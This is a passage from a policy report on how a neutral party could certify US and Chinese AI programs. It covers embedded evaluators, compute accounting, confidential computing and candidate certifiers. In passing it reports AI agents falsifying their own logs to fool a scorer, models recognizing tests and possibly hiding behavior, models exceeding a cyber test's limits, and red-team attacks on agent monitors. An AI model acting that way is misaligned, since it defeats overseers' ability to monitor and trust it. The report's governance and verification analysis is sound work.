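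METR is a more independent evaluator. It got access to Anthropic in October on much better terms than it had for its June test at OpenAI, according to Reuters' *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*. Anthropic may require narrow redactions but cannot veto findings, and METR may publicly question a redaction without revealing the redacted material. Other evaluators have less freedom. SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, is reviewing one chapter of a risk report and needs approval to publish. Anthropic decides how much access each evaluator gets.

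OpenAI signed agreements with four evaluators on 16 November. The table compares them with METR's placement at Anthropic.

| Evaluator | Work agreed | Main restriction |
|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Six people examine risks, incidents and safety practices, with access like that of Anthropic's own risk teams | No customer data, legally privileged information or model architecture |
| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Six people spend four months checking whether models could secretly work against OpenAI | It may publish what employees say only if OpenAI formally confirms it or other evidence establishes it |
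| METR at OpenAI | Looks for misbehavior in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, or training by trial and reward | Covers one training run, with the scope of a second study unsettled |
| Transluce at OpenAI | Spends six weeks judging the quality of OpenAI's tests of model behavior | It may not publish results about models used only internally |
| Goodfire at OpenAI | Studies the inner workings of models and helps to monitor training | Reports mainly to OpenAI's own researchers |

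OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential evidence, but it may not ask Apollo to remove a finding merely because it is unfavorable. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz still argues that the agreements fall well short of Altman's pledge. The evaluators have no access to the company's internal chat and can speak only to some employees, and none of the projects checks whether OpenAI follows its own safety rules. OpenAI presented the projects as a first phase, so the next contracts will show whether it intends to keep the pledge.

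Short projects can still find serious problems. By March 2026, one METR employee had spent three weeks attacking part of Anthropic's system for monitoring its own agents, and in October METR and Redwood reported a similar exercise at OpenAI. METR said both exercises found new weaknesses.

Embedding evaluators also creates another place from which secrets can leak. METR disclosed in August 2026 that attackers had stolen one of its access keys, which was for publicly available models, and had later probed its computer systems. It believed they had obtained nothing sensitive. An evaluator that accepts a dangerous model also has to contain it as well as keep it secret. OpenAI (2026) reported that its models had exceeded the intended limits of a cyber test at two outside testers, in some cases with safeguards deliberately lowered.

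### A voluntary auditor and a legal duty

On 29 September, the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceXAI signed an accord at the White House. They promised to monitor their systems' capabilities and to work with "an independent external auditor or evaluator" on their safety practices, according to NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026). The promise is voluntary. A company could satisfy that wording with an evaluator it chose and paid, even one that saw much less than METR sees at Anthropic.

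Illinois requires audits by law. The Decoder lists the state's SB 315 among the transparency bills that Anthropic supported. Under a legal duty, a company cannot drop the audit when it expects a bad result, and the state can punish it for refusing. But a company that picks and pays its auditor may prefer one that finds little, so the rules on appointment and access matter as much as the duty.

An audit has a different purpose from most model tests. An auditor might confirm that a company ran every test it promised, even if those tests were poor, while an embedded evaluator with enough freedom could ask whether they were the right tests. Amodei proposed writing both audits and embedded evaluators into law in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published in November 2026.

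### What Chinese regulators can see

China gives its regulators broader formal access than American companies give their evaluators. Rules that took effect in August 2023 require providers of generative AI to cooperate with official inspections and explain the source, scale and type of their training data, how people labeled it and how the algorithm works. Officials must keep trade secrets confidential.

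Providers whose services could influence public opinion must also pass a security assessment and register their algorithms. A standard published in 2024 called for a bank of at least 2,000 test questions. Reviewers would check the answers to at least 1,000 of them, and at least 90 percent had to be acceptable. Many of the questions concern politically forbidden content, so passing is weak evidence of whether a model would help a hacker or deceive its developer.

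The 2023 rules also exempt models that a company develops but does not offer to the public in China. A Chinese model like the unreleased one that attacked Hugging Face could therefore be exempt. No independent evaluator is known to work inside a Chinese AI company on an ongoing basis, and Chinese regulators do not publish reviews like METR's. Foreign governments learn almost nothing from China's inspections, although the Chinese government may learn a great deal.

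Foreigners can test some Chinese models without permission because the developers publish the weights. In September 2025, CAISI tested DeepSeek's models on its own computers and judged them less capable and less secure than American ones. Such tests require no inspectors in China, but they reveal nothing about unpublished models, including any still in training. The American commerce secretary presented the result as a victory for American AI, which is unlikely to persuade Beijing that CAISI is neutral. Beijing might also distrust American nonprofits.

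### Models that recognize a test

Some AI models can tell that they are probably being tested, a problem inspectors do not normally face with a centrifuge. In *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (2025), Needham and colleagues gave several models a mixture of transcripts from tests and from real use. Given one of each, the best model would have ranked the test as more test-like about 83 percent of the time, versus 92 percent for the human comparison group. A model that recognizes a test could behave well only when tested, though recognition does not prove that it will.

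If a dangerous model recognizes a test and hides its behavior with probability $a$, the chance of detection $d$ in the earlier formula for a clean inspection falls to $d(1-a)$. With invented values of 90 percent for $d$ and 80 percent for $a$, the chance of detection is only 18 percent. A clean result would then lower a government's suspicion from, say, 10 percent to about 8 percent, compared with about 1 percent if the model never hid its behavior. Nobody knows the right value of $a$ for a new model. Running more tests of the same kind may not help much, since a model that recognizes one will probably recognize the others.

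According to a summary by PulseAugur, METR agreed with Anthropic in March 2026 that the sabotage risk from Claude Opus 4.6 was low, but worried that the model's awareness of being tested had weakened the evidence.

Evaluators can respond by making tests more realistic or by reading the model's reasoning for signs that it suspects a test. They can also examine records of ordinary work, which is one of the best arguments for embedding evaluators in companies. Apollo, for example, plans to check whether models have tried to subvert OpenAI during internal use. But the Hugging Face agents falsified parts of their own records to see whether they could fool a scorer. METR argued in October that companies should therefore protect their logging tools as critical security equipment.

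## What a neutral certifier of AI programs could check and report

The evaluators inside American AI companies agree with the company on which questions they will answer. A neutral certifier between two governments would need questions that both governments accept. It could not answer "Is this AI program a threat?" because that depends on what the host intends and what the rival fears, and a certifier can't measure either. It can test narrower claims about computers and models, but the two governments would first have to decide which claims, taken together, would reassure them.

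### Five claims a certifier could test

The table lists five candidates. The judgments about readiness draw mainly on Harack and colleagues, Baker and colleagues, and Scher and Thiergart's *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2024).

| Claim | Evidence needed | Secrets at risk | Readiness |
|---|---|---|---|
| No training run has exceeded a compute limit | Chip counts, operating records, repeats of sampled work | The host's computing power and how efficiently it trains | Rough checks are possible with inspectors on site |
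| Declared data centers do only what their owners declare | Records of data traffic, power readings, repeats of sampled work | Training code and data, customers, military users | Not verifiable today, perhaps within five years |
| Tested capabilities are below a threshold | Tests on the real model | The weights and the test questions | Small pilots, with unreliable tests |
| The weights are secure against theft | Trial break-ins, limits on outgoing data, staff interviews | Weak points in the defenses | Ordinary security tests exist, but resistance to a foreign state is hard to show |
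| There is no large undeclared facility | Chip sales, satellite images, power use, informants | Military sites and intelligence sources | Workable for large sites, poor for small or concealed ones |

Scher and Thiergart think that most of the technical methods need years of research, but that inspectors can often do the same job if the host lets them in. Inspectors could start counting chips and installing cameras immediately, so the checks available soonest are among the most intrusive. Harack and colleagues are more hopeful about equipment attached outside the chips, which they think engineers might design and build within months. Nobody has tried any of this on a large data center run by an unwilling host.

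To show that it has stayed below the compute limit, the host has to account for its chips' time. Suppose it has $N$ chips, each doing $s$ useful operations a second, for $T$ seconds. If $C_i$ is the verified compute of each declared job and $L$ is the limit, the certifier needs to find that

$$NsT-\sum_i C_i < L.$$

NVIDIA's H100, a common AI chip, might manage about $4\times10^{14}$ useful operations (FLOP) a second in training. At that rate, 20,000 chips could do $6.2\times10^{25}$ FLOP in 90 days. To rule out a training run above a limit of $10^{25}$ FLOP, the certifier would have to verify about 84 percent of their work. Over a full year it would have to verify 96 percent, because a cheat can spread a forbidden run over many small periods of unverified work. A cheat can also combine unverified work at several data centers. Baker and colleagues suggest a safety margin for such cases, such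 as halving the limit that applies to each part of the check.

Testing a model's capabilities puts both sides' secrets at risk. The host wants to protect its weights, and the rival may want to protect its test questions, since a host that knew them could train its model to do badly on them. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) points out that nuclear inspectors can check physical measurements against objective standards, but no comparable method yet exists for predicting what harm an AI system might do. Some models can also detect when they are being tested. The certifier should therefore report only that a model scored below a certain level on certain tests, which is a much weaker claim than saying it cannot do something dangerous.

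The claim that a program is "secure against theft" also needs a narrower definition. A certifier could check, for example, how much data can leave a building. If a model's weights fill one terabyte and the outgoing cables can carry only 10 gigabytes a day, a hacker would need 100 days to copy them. An employee could carry them out on a disk in an afternoon, so the certifier would also have to check how people are searched at the door. A yes/no attestation suits this claim better than the others, because detailed findings would show a thief where to break in. But the attestation may not calm a rival that relies on sabotage, since the defenses that stop thieves also stop saboteurs.

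### Turning private records into a yes or a no

Suppose the limit is $10^{25}$ FLOP and the host declares a run of $8\times10^{24}$. Harack et al. and Baker et al. both describe how a trusted cluster, a small data center that both governments inspect and guard, could check this without showing anyone the model. During training, the host regularly saves the half-trained weights, along with the code and data it is using. It keeps these records and gives the certifier only their hashes. A hash is a short string calculated from a file, and it changes if anyone alters the file, so the host cannot later rewrite its records undetected.

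After the training run, the certifier picks stretches of it at random. The host loads the weights from the start of each stretch into the trusted cluster, along with the code and data. The cluster checks the hashes, repeats that part of the training and compares the result with the next saved copy. The two need not match exactly, because different chips can give slightly different results for the same calculation. An agreed program then adds up the operations and releases only "yes" or "no," and the operators wipe the machines.

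*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) proposes hashing all the data that enters or leaves a data center. An optical splitter would let the host see everything the certifier receives, so neither side would have to trust the other's chips. The certifier would need to check only a small sample of the host's records. By the paper's calculation, 3,200 random checks would have a 96 percent chance of exposing a host that had falsified 0.1 percent of them, however large the data center is. The paper estimates that a demonstration device would cost about as much as employing a small team of engineers for a few months. The device would not stop secret work inside the data center, but it would make it hard to send the results out through the cables.

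A certifier could look for secret training inside a declared data center by measuring the electric current its chips draw. In *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, Kimpson (2026) clamped a probe to the power supply of one NVIDIA chip running a small model and recorded the current during permitted work. A program then flagged anything different. It detected all 188 episodes of training hidden among permitted work, typically within three seconds, and raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours. At the same rate, a data center with 10,000 chips would produce more than 1,100 false alarms an hour, so a certifier would have to look for patterns across many chips.

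Kimpson also showed how a host could defeat the check. The program sets its alarm level from a recording of honest work. When Kimpson added 90 seconds of training to about 28 minutes of this recording, the program missed one kind of hidden training completely and still raised no extra alarms on honest work. A certifier using it would have given false assurance with no sign that anything was wrong.

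### Confidential computing and its weak points

*Double Blind Evals* (2026) explains how confidential computing could do some of this on ordinary servers. The manufacturer burns secret numbers into each chip and publishes a certificate for the signing key that the chip derives from them. As the software loads, the hardware hashes every layer and signs a report of the hashes. The host and the certifier have both read the agreed program beforehand, so each can check that the hashes match it. Each also supplies a random number that must appear in the report, which shows that the report is new. Then the host sends its encrypted weights, the certifier sends its encrypted tests, and the program releases a pass or a fail. Baker and colleagues report that the UK AI Security Institute has tried confidential safety tests of this kind with Anthropic and OpenMined, a nonprofit that develops privacy software.

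All of this depends on the manufacturer keeping its keys safe. Intel, AMD and NVIDIA are American, so Beijing might suspect that Washington could obtain their keys. Washington would have the same worry about Huawei's. *Proof of Cloud* (2025) describes attacks that require physical access to the machine, cost under $1,000, and that Intel and AMD do not claim to prevent. A host that tests its model in its own building has that access, so the two sides would still want a jointly guarded site.

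The signed report also proves only which program ran. *Enforcing Accountable Disclosure in Confidential AI* (2026) points out that a protected program can still send data over the network, so both sides must examine what it releases.

Confidential computing has also been hard to scale. In April, *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) considered it suitable for checks on a single chip but not yet for a full frontier training run. By August, *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026) described a newer system that also encrypts the links between several chips. But *AI Security Priorities* (2026) calls the gap between demonstrations and working products "substantial," and *Beyond Training* (2026) found that none of the four AI vendors' interfaces it examined gave customers access to NVIDIA's version. For now, confidential computing is better suited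 to testing one finished model than to certifying everything a data center did in a year.

Engineers are starting to test whole systems. Amodo, which makes verification hardware, is building a pilot system to repeat computations on a rack of NVIDIA chips, according to its paper *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development*. Another company, Lucid Computing, runs a test site where a government-funded team tries to defeat the equipment and publishes both failures and successes. Both companies have an interest in the field's success, so the published failures will be especially useful.

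### What short answers give away

A yes/no attestation looks safe, but a rival can learn a lot from several of them. Suppose it knows only that a model's training compute lies between $10^{25}$ and $10^{29}$ FLOP. If it may choose each threshold after hearing the previous answer, it can keep halving the range, as inspectors could with an adjustable warhead detector. On a logarithmic scale, $n$ answers narrow the range to a factor of

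$$10^{4/2^n}.$$

Five answers narrow the figure to a range spanning a factor of about 1.3. If the true figure were $3\times10^{26}$, for example, the rival would ask about $10^{27}$, $10^{26}$, $10^{26.5}$, $10^{26.25}$ and $10^{26.375}$, and learn that the figure lay between $2.4\times10^{26}$ and $3.2\times10^{26}$. Ten answers would narrow it to within about 1 percent.

The two governments must therefore fix the questions in advance. Five evenly spaced thresholds would leave a range whose top is about 4.6 times its bottom. A single question about the agreed limit would reveal only whether the figure was above or below it.

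Weekly answers to a fixed question also leak information. A rival that knows when a run began and learns in which week it passed $10^{26}$ FLOP can estimate the host's computing speed. The subject of a question matters as well as the number of questions. An answer to "Does the model use this training method?" could help a competitor more than an exact compute figure.

Detailed findings would expose the chip numbers, the efficiency and perhaps the methods, but they would also let readers judge how strong the evidence was.

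### Errors, disputes and crises

A yes/no answer hides uncertainty. Suppose the limit is $10^{25}$ FLOP and the certifier estimates that a run used $9.5\times10^{24}$, give or take 10 percent. The run may have exceeded the limit, so the certifier cannot honestly say yes or no. Detailed findings would show how close the estimate was to the limit. A yes/no system could require the whole margin of error to lie below the limit for a yes, but then some honest hosts would fail.

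The rival also has little chance to contest a bare "yes." With detailed findings, it could compare the chip count with its satellite pictures and object to a particular number. Without them, it could partly compensate by contesting the method beforehand, which could involve reading the program, supplying some of the secret tests and inspecting the trusted cluster. A host that receives a bare "no" cannot correct a mistake that nobody has described to it, so the host should get the reasons even if the public and the rival get only one word.

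In a crisis, leaders may have only an hour to decide, too little time to read a long technical report. A short answer is quick to deliver and hard to misquote, but leaders would need to know how old it was. Suppose a host has used $4\times10^{25}$ of a permitted $10^{26}$ FLOP and has 50,000 chips working at the rate assumed earlier. It could reach the limit in about 35 days, so a month-old certificate would be weak evidence that it was still under the limit. The certifier could print an expiry date on each certificate, but a date calculated from the host's own figures would give the rival a clue to those figures. Using the same short validity period for every host would avoid this but would require more inspections.

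### When the answer is no

A rival that expects a "yes" from the certifier may treat anything else as a reason to strike. Baker and colleagues note that an agreement could presume a violation if a party refuses to cooperate. Such a rule discourages stalling but also makes a missing certificate more alarming.

A certificate that almost every honest state receives is very reassuring, but losing it is more dangerous because rivals have more reason to suspect cheating. Suppose a rival thinks there is a 10 percent chance that the host is cheating, and that 80 percent of cheats fail to get a certificate. If only 5 percent of honest hosts also fail, a missing certificate raises the rival's estimate to 64 percent. If 30 percent of honest hosts fail, because of broken sensors or disputes over access, the estimate rises to only about 23 percent.

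A failed capabilities check may be the most dangerous result, because the rival learns that the model it feared already exists. If the certifier finds a problem during training, the host can stop the run before the model is finished. Governments that want to avoid a war should therefore prefer checks before and during training to a verdict at the end.

The host's declarations of its data centers may also have shown the rival where to strike. Baker and colleagues reply that the United States and the Soviet Union told each other where their nuclear weapons bases were, and that deterrence and shielding can reduce the risk. The comparison is only partly reassuring, because an attack on a nuclear base risked immediate nuclear retaliation, while a government might hope to destroy a data center without starting a nuclear war. Harack and colleagues propose research on data centers in containers that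 the host could move to undisclosed places after inspection. Moving them would make them harder to bomb but also harder to monitor.

### Between one word and a full report

The certifier could first notify the host privately and give it a fixed time to explain or correct the problem. The host might use that time to hide evidence. Hashes stop it from altering records it has already committed to, but not from moving chips or finishing the run. In ten days, 100,000 chips could do about $3.5\times10^{25}$ FLOP at the earlier rate. So the host should have to stop the disputed work during the notice period, with sensors to confirm that the chips are idle.

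The notice would stay private only if the timing of the certificate didn't reveal it. If certificates usually appeared within two days, the rival would infer from a ten-day delay that a notice had been sent. To prevent this, the certifier could include the notice period in every inspection and publish all results on fixed dates.

Graded conclusions would also help, because a bare "no" could mean either a proven violation or an unfinished check. The table gives one possible scale. Its later steps draw on Baker and colleagues' list of responses to ambiguous evidence.

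| Conclusion | What it means | What happens next |
|---|---|---|
| Confirmed | The evidence supports the claim with the agreed margin | Nothing until the next inspection |
| Incomplete for outside reasons | Equipment failed, or inspectors could not travel | The certifier repeats the check by a set date |
| Incomplete because of the host | The host withheld evidence and offered no adequate substitute | The certifier investigates, and the disputed chips stop |
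| Contradicted | The evidence shows that the claim is false | A panel reviews the details, and the governments consult before any penalty |

A host could still try to disguise a refusal as a broken sensor, so the certifier would have to investigate repeated failures. The scale also reveals a little more than a yes or a no, but that seems acceptable because it keeps a rival from mistaking a power cut for a violation.

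The panel could include scientists from both countries and elsewhere. They would read the evidence at a guarded site, take no copies and report whether it supported the conclusion. The rival would then have an opinion from people it had helped to choose. But scientists remember what they read, and UNSCOM's history shows how governments can exploit experts they lend. So the panel should see error rates, gaps in the records and the results of sampled checks, but not training code or the addresses of military users. It could get more sensitive details a year or two later, when they would be less useful to a competitor, though that would be too late to help in a crisis.

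Some proposals rely less on an intermediary. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes a technical body to coordinate verification but would also support independent checks by the United States and China. Each government would have more reason to believe the result because it could check for itself, but it would also learn more about the other's program.

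### Hidden data centers

A certificate for declared data centers gives little assurance if the dangerous work is done elsewhere, as it was in Iraq. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) examines how small a facility outsiders could find. It relies on a single study, in which a program searching satellite images recognized every data center above 10 megawatts, or about 10,000 H100 chips, and missed all the smaller ones in its sample. The table combines the paper's findings with the time each hidden cluster would need to complete a forbidden run, assuming each chip performs $4\times10^{14}$ useful operations per second.

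| Hidden H100 chips | What an outsider might notice | Time to $10^{24}$ FLOP | Time to $10^{25}$ FLOP | Time to $10^{27}$ FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | Nothing distinctive, as they fit in a 12-meter container | 10 months | 8 years | Centuries |
| 1,000 | Cooling equipment like a hospital's or hotel's | 1 month | 10 months | 79 years |
| 10,000 | A large cooling plant, unless someone conceals it | 3 days | 1 month | 8 years |
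| 100,000 | A site that is difficult to conceal | 7 hours | 3 days | 10 months |

How serious this objection is depends on the chosen limit. Four of the proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compare would ban training above a limit, which ranges from $10^{24}$ to $10^{27}$ FLOP. A hidden cluster of 10,000 chips would need only about three days to reach $10^{24}$, but it would need years to reach $10^{27}$, and inspectors would have that long to find it. Scher and colleagues, who propose the limit of $10^{24}$, would therefore ban clusters of more than 16 H100 chips outside monitored sites. Sixteen such chips would need about five years to reach the limit, but inspectors would struggle to find everyone who had 100.

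Concealment makes all of this harder. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that nobody can rule out hidden facilities with between 10,000 and 100,000 chips. Public sources link 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to an owner, and they think about a million might remain unaccounted for after further tracing. *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* (2026) considers whether states could hide chips under the sea. Inspectors have a better chance with future chips, because very few companies can make the most advanced ones. A certifier should report the size of facility it could have detected. It might be able to defend a finding of "no sign of an undeclared site with more than 100,000 chips", but it couldn't defend "no undeclared sites".

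### Better algorithms

As training methods improve, developers need less compute to reach the same capability. If the requirement fell by two-thirds every year, for example, a model that needs $10^{27}$ FLOP today would need only $10^{25}$ in a little over four years. A fixed compute limit would therefore allow increasingly dangerous models. If the limit were repeatedly lowered, it would soon cover training runs small enough to hide. In either case, an accurate certificate could stop being reassuring.

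Scher and colleagues would therefore also restrict research on algorithms, and check this through interviews and whistleblowers. Such research needs far less equipment than a large training run, and inspectors would have to ask about the host's most valuable ideas. Baker and colleagues doubt that any agreement could prevent a given capability forever, but think verification could give governments time to prepare defenses before the capability spreads. On that view, the two governments should review the limit regularly and rely more on tests of what models can do. Faster progress would make the certifier depend more on these tests, which are its least reliable evidence.

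### Peaceful models with military uses

A model that finds software flaws for a bank can also find them for an army's hackers. The host can also retrain a finished civilian model on military data, and Baker and colleagues note that small systems may be enough for narrow military tasks. Their methods cover activities that use thousands of chips for months, so a military unit could do this work on a scale too small for those methods to cover.

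Nuclear inspectors face a similar problem with enrichment plants, but they can measure whether uranium has reached bomb grade. A model's weights look the same whether a hospital or a missile command is using them. Harack and colleagues think outsiders can verify rules on AI-enabled weapons only to a very limited extent today, and only to a limited extent after five years of serious work.

A certifier could confirm that a particular data center was running a particular model, and perhaps that the model had not changed since its last test. It could not guarantee that nobody would use a copy elsewhere for war. The certifier may be able to reassure a rival that fears one enormous training run, but no certificate about training will help much if the rival fears the ordinary military use of models that both countries already have. In that case, the two governments would need to negotiate about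 the weapons themselves.

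## Who could certify US and Chinese AI programs

No organization certifies one government's AI program to another, and none of the candidates considered here has publicly offered to. Some are only proposals. Others test models, host conferences or write scientific reports, and governments would have to give them new powers before they could certify a government's AI program.

### What a certifier would need

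Both governments have to accept the certifier, because the host must be willing to let it in and the rival must be willing to believe its report. Their acceptance depends heavily on who decides what the certifier checks. Cai Cuihong, deputy director of an AI governance center at Fudan University in Shanghai, wrote in May 2026 that China would not accept "technology-review or compliance frameworks defined unilaterally by the US." *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic* (2026), which collects such views, notes that they are not official policy. But her remark suggests that Beijing would reject even a Swiss inspector who used an American checklist, and Washington would presumably reject a Chinese checklist.

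The two governments could choose the certifier's senior staff by elimination. Each could strike up to seven names from a list of 15 qualified candidates, or $k$ names from a list of $2k+1$, and at least one would remain. They would still have to agree on who writes the list, and the remaining candidate may be the person both governments know least about.

The certifier also needs people who can repeat part of a training run, spot an altered chip and notice when a model recognizes a test. Most of them work for AI companies or governments. Borrowed staff would stay loyal to their employers, which is why UNMOVIC, the later inspectorate in Iraq, wanted UN-paid staff and accepted intelligence without giving any back. The same rules would be a sensible minimum here. They would do little against hackers, though, and a body holding both countries' secrets would be a target for every capable intelligence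 service. Leaving most of the evidence under joint guard in the country being inspected would be safer.

Without legal immunity, a court could order the certifier to hand over its files. A 1946 convention protects the UN's archives from search and seizure wherever they are. In the United States, a statute also gives immunity to international organizations that the president designates. But the Supreme Court ruled in *Jam v. International Finance Corporation* (2019) that this immunity is no stronger than that of foreign governments, which people can sue over commercial activities. A certifier would therefore want its immunity written into a treaty. The certifier would not have to be an intergovernmental body. The International Committee of the Red Cross is legally a Swiss private association, yet in 1999 the UN tribunal for the former Yugoslavia ruled that its staff did not have to testify.

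A certifier's independence depends on when governments pay it as well as how much. A government that pays every year can threaten to stop after an unwelcome finding. If the two governments funded an endowment instead, they would have to pay in \$5 billion at the start, assuming the certifier cost \$200 million a year and could safely spend 4 percent of the endowment annually. Depositing five years' costs in advance would be cheaper, but the certifier would become vulnerable again as the deposit ran down.

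The last requirement is that neither government can use chips or trade to pressure the certifier. A certifier that repeats training runs needs advanced chips, and the United States controls exports of the best ones. China can restrict exports of gallium, germanium and other minerals. Either government could also pressure the certifier indirectly by punishing the country where it has its headquarters.

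### The candidates

The table applies these tests to seven candidates. The entries are judgments about how each candidate would perform if governments asked it to certify AI programs.

| Candidate | Accepted by both governments | Technical skill | Resistance to espionage | Legal immunity | Independent money | Free from chip and trade pressure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| New agency on the IAEA model | Possible if both write its rules | None yet | Depends on its rules | Yes, by treaty | Only if members pay in advance | Partly, but it would need American chips |
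| UN scientific panel on AI | Opposed by Washington | Strong in research, none in inspection | Not designed to hold secrets | Probably, as UN experts | Weak | Fairly free |
| Switzerland | Plausible | Good but small | Damaged by the Crypto affair | Could grant it at home | Yes | No |
| Singapore | Plausible | Good but small | Untested | Could grant it at home | Yes | No |
| Network of AI safety institutes | No, since China is outside it | Strong | Poor, as members answer to governments | None of its own | No | No |
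| China's proposed organization | Unlikely in Washington | None shown | Washington would doubt it | Would need a treaty | Unclear | Exposed to Chinese pressure |
| Private evaluators | Unlikely in Beijing | Strong | Weak against a state | None | Partly | No |

A new agency has had prominent supporters. In *Governance of superintelligence* (2023), OpenAI's leaders wrote that the world would probably need something like the IAEA for the most advanced AI projects, and the UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, soon said he was open to the idea. But a UN advisory body, in *Governing AI for Humanity* (2024), declined to recommend such an agency for the time being. A new agency could in principle meet most of the tests, because its founders could write the rules to fit, but it would take the longest to build. President Eisenhower proposed an atomic agency in December 1953, the IAEA came into existence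 in July 1957, and its first safeguards rules followed in 1961. American support is also doubtful. In November 2026 Trump said the United States opposed "any form of globalist regulation" of AI, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*.

In August 2025 the UN General Assembly created the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI. Its 40 members serve as individuals, and no more than two may share a nationality. They summarize existing research in an annual report that may not prescribe policy, and military AI is outside their mandate. The panel therefore has no right to enter a data center and no reason to hold secrets. The United States voted against the appointment of its members in February 2026. The panel might still help with a smaller task, such as reporting whether a proposed test measures what its designers claim. The Security Council can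 order inspections, as it did in Iraq, but the United States or China could veto them.

Switzerland has the longest record as an intermediary, and it represented American interests in Iran for decades after 1980. It also has technical ability. In 2025 its federal universities released Apertus, an open AI model they had trained on a public supercomputer. The government has agreed to host an international AI summit in Geneva in 2027, but that is a much smaller commitment than offering to inspect AI programs. Kaspersky's move to Zurich showed that being based in Switzerland does only a limited amount to reassure customers. The case of Crypto AG, a Swiss maker of cipher machines, is more damaging. Journalists revealed in 2020 that the CIA and West German intelligence had secretly owned the company and rigged machines it sold to more than 100 countries. A Swiss parliamentary inquiry then found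 that Swiss intelligence had known since 1993. Beijing would remember this if a Swiss laboratory offered to examine its models.

Switzerland is also vulnerable to economic pressure from the United States. In January 2025 the Biden administration issued a rule that would have limited how many advanced chips Switzerland and most other countries could buy. The Trump administration dropped the rule before it took effect, then imposed a 39 percent tariff on Swiss goods that August and agreed to reduce it in November. Neither measure concerned AI inspection, but a Swiss certifier would know that Washington could take similar measures again.

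Singapore has worked harder than most countries to keep American and Chinese researchers talking. In 2025 it brought in experts from both countries to write the *Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*. The National University of Singapore also helped organize a forum in Hong Kong in late 2026, along with universities from Hong Kong and Beijing. But in 2025 Singapore charged three men with fraud in a case about servers that might have contained restricted Nvidia chips, and American suspicion has continued. On 16 November 2026 the United States announced that shipments of advanced chips to Singapore and four other countries would need a license unless the buyer was headquartered in the United States, according to HeadTopics' *Trump and Xi Show Warmth at APEC*. A trusted cluster in Singapore might therefore need a US license to replace its hardware.

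The network of national AI safety institutes began in November 2024 with ten members, including the United States, Britain, Japan, Singapore and the European Union. Its members have tested models together and compared their methods, so they have more relevant experience than any UN body. China is not a member, but Chinese institutions have formed a counterpart, the China AI Safety and Development Association. The two groups could run the same test separately and compare results. This would improve the science, but each institute would still answer to its own government.

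China proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization in July 2025. That November, according to the Greek news site Liberal.gr, Xi told Asian and Pacific leaders that the organization could set rules and make AI a public good for the world, and Chinese officials suggested Shanghai as its headquarters. The report doesn't mention inspectors. The United States would find it hard to trust a certifier based in Shanghai, just as China would distrust one based in Washington.

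Private evaluators such as METR and Apollo have the most practice at reading a company's internal records. But their agreements are with American companies, and they cannot resist a subpoena or match the defenses of a foreign ministry. They could train a certifier's staff or supply tests, but to become the certifier they would need a new legal status and many more people approved by Beijing.

### Brazil and Argentina inspect each other

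Rivals that cannot find a neutral party can inspect each other through a joint body. Brazil and Argentina did this with their nuclear programs. Both had secretly developed uranium enrichment under military rule, and neither had joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty. Argentina revealed its enrichment plant in 1983, and Brazil announced its own success in 1987. Each government told the other before it told the public. The two presidents then visited each other's enrichment plants, and technical staff began to meet.

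In July 1991 Brazil and Argentina agreed to use nuclear energy only for peaceful purposes and created the Brazilian–Argentine Agency for Accounting and Control of Nuclear Materials (ABACC), based in Rio de Janeiro. Each government appoints two of the four members of the commission that oversees it. Each country's inspectors inspect the other's plants. Most work for their own country's nuclear organizations and join ABACC only for particular missions.

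ABACC has kept working for more than three decades, through severe economic crises and several changes of government in both countries. Argentina joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1995 and Brazil in 1998. When the Nuclear Suppliers Group set conditions for selling enrichment technology in 2011, it accepted their arrangement as a temporary substitute for the Additional Protocol.

The history also shows why the model is hard to copy. Civilians had replaced the generals in both countries and wanted closer trade, so suspicion had already eased before the inspections began and confirmed the improvement. Both governments also resented outside pressure to accept the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which gave them a common reason to show that they could police themselves.

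Two governments that inspect only each other could agree to overlook each other's violations, so outsiders did not rely on ABACC alone. In December 1991, Brazil, Argentina, ABACC and the IAEA signed an agreement under which the IAEA draws its own conclusions. A joint American and Chinese body would raise the same worry for everyone else, since the two countries might agree to tolerate dangerous work that gave them both a lead.

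For the two rivals, the greater difficulty is that inspectors could leak secrets. An Argentine engineer who inspects a Brazilian plant could take what they learn back to an Argentine laboratory. Brazil accepted this risk, although it guarded its centrifuges closely enough to hide them behind panels at Resende. The United States and China would have far more to lose from letting each other's inspectors into their data centers. A joint body could still check evidence that reveals little, such as seals and cameras on idle chips, or guard a trusted cluster whose outputs the two sides have already agreed to limit.

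### The neutral commission in Korea

Under the armistice that stopped the Korean War in July 1953, each side instead chose neutral countries it trusted. These countries would form a Neutral Nations Supervisory Commission to check that neither side brought in troops or weapons except as replacements. The UN Command, the American-led force that had fought for South Korea, proposed Sweden, Switzerland and Norway. The North Korean and Chinese commanders proposed Poland, Czechoslovakia and the Soviet Union. The Americans refused to accept the Soviet Union as a neutral, and the two sides eventually agreed to drop both it and Norway.

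The Korean armistice defined a neutral nation as one whose combat forces had not fought in Korea. Poland and Czechoslovakia met that definition, but they were communist allies of the Soviet Union. The other pair was Sweden and Switzerland. Twenty inspection teams, each with officers from both pairs, were to watch five ports of entry in the North and five in the South, or travel to the scene of a suspected violation.

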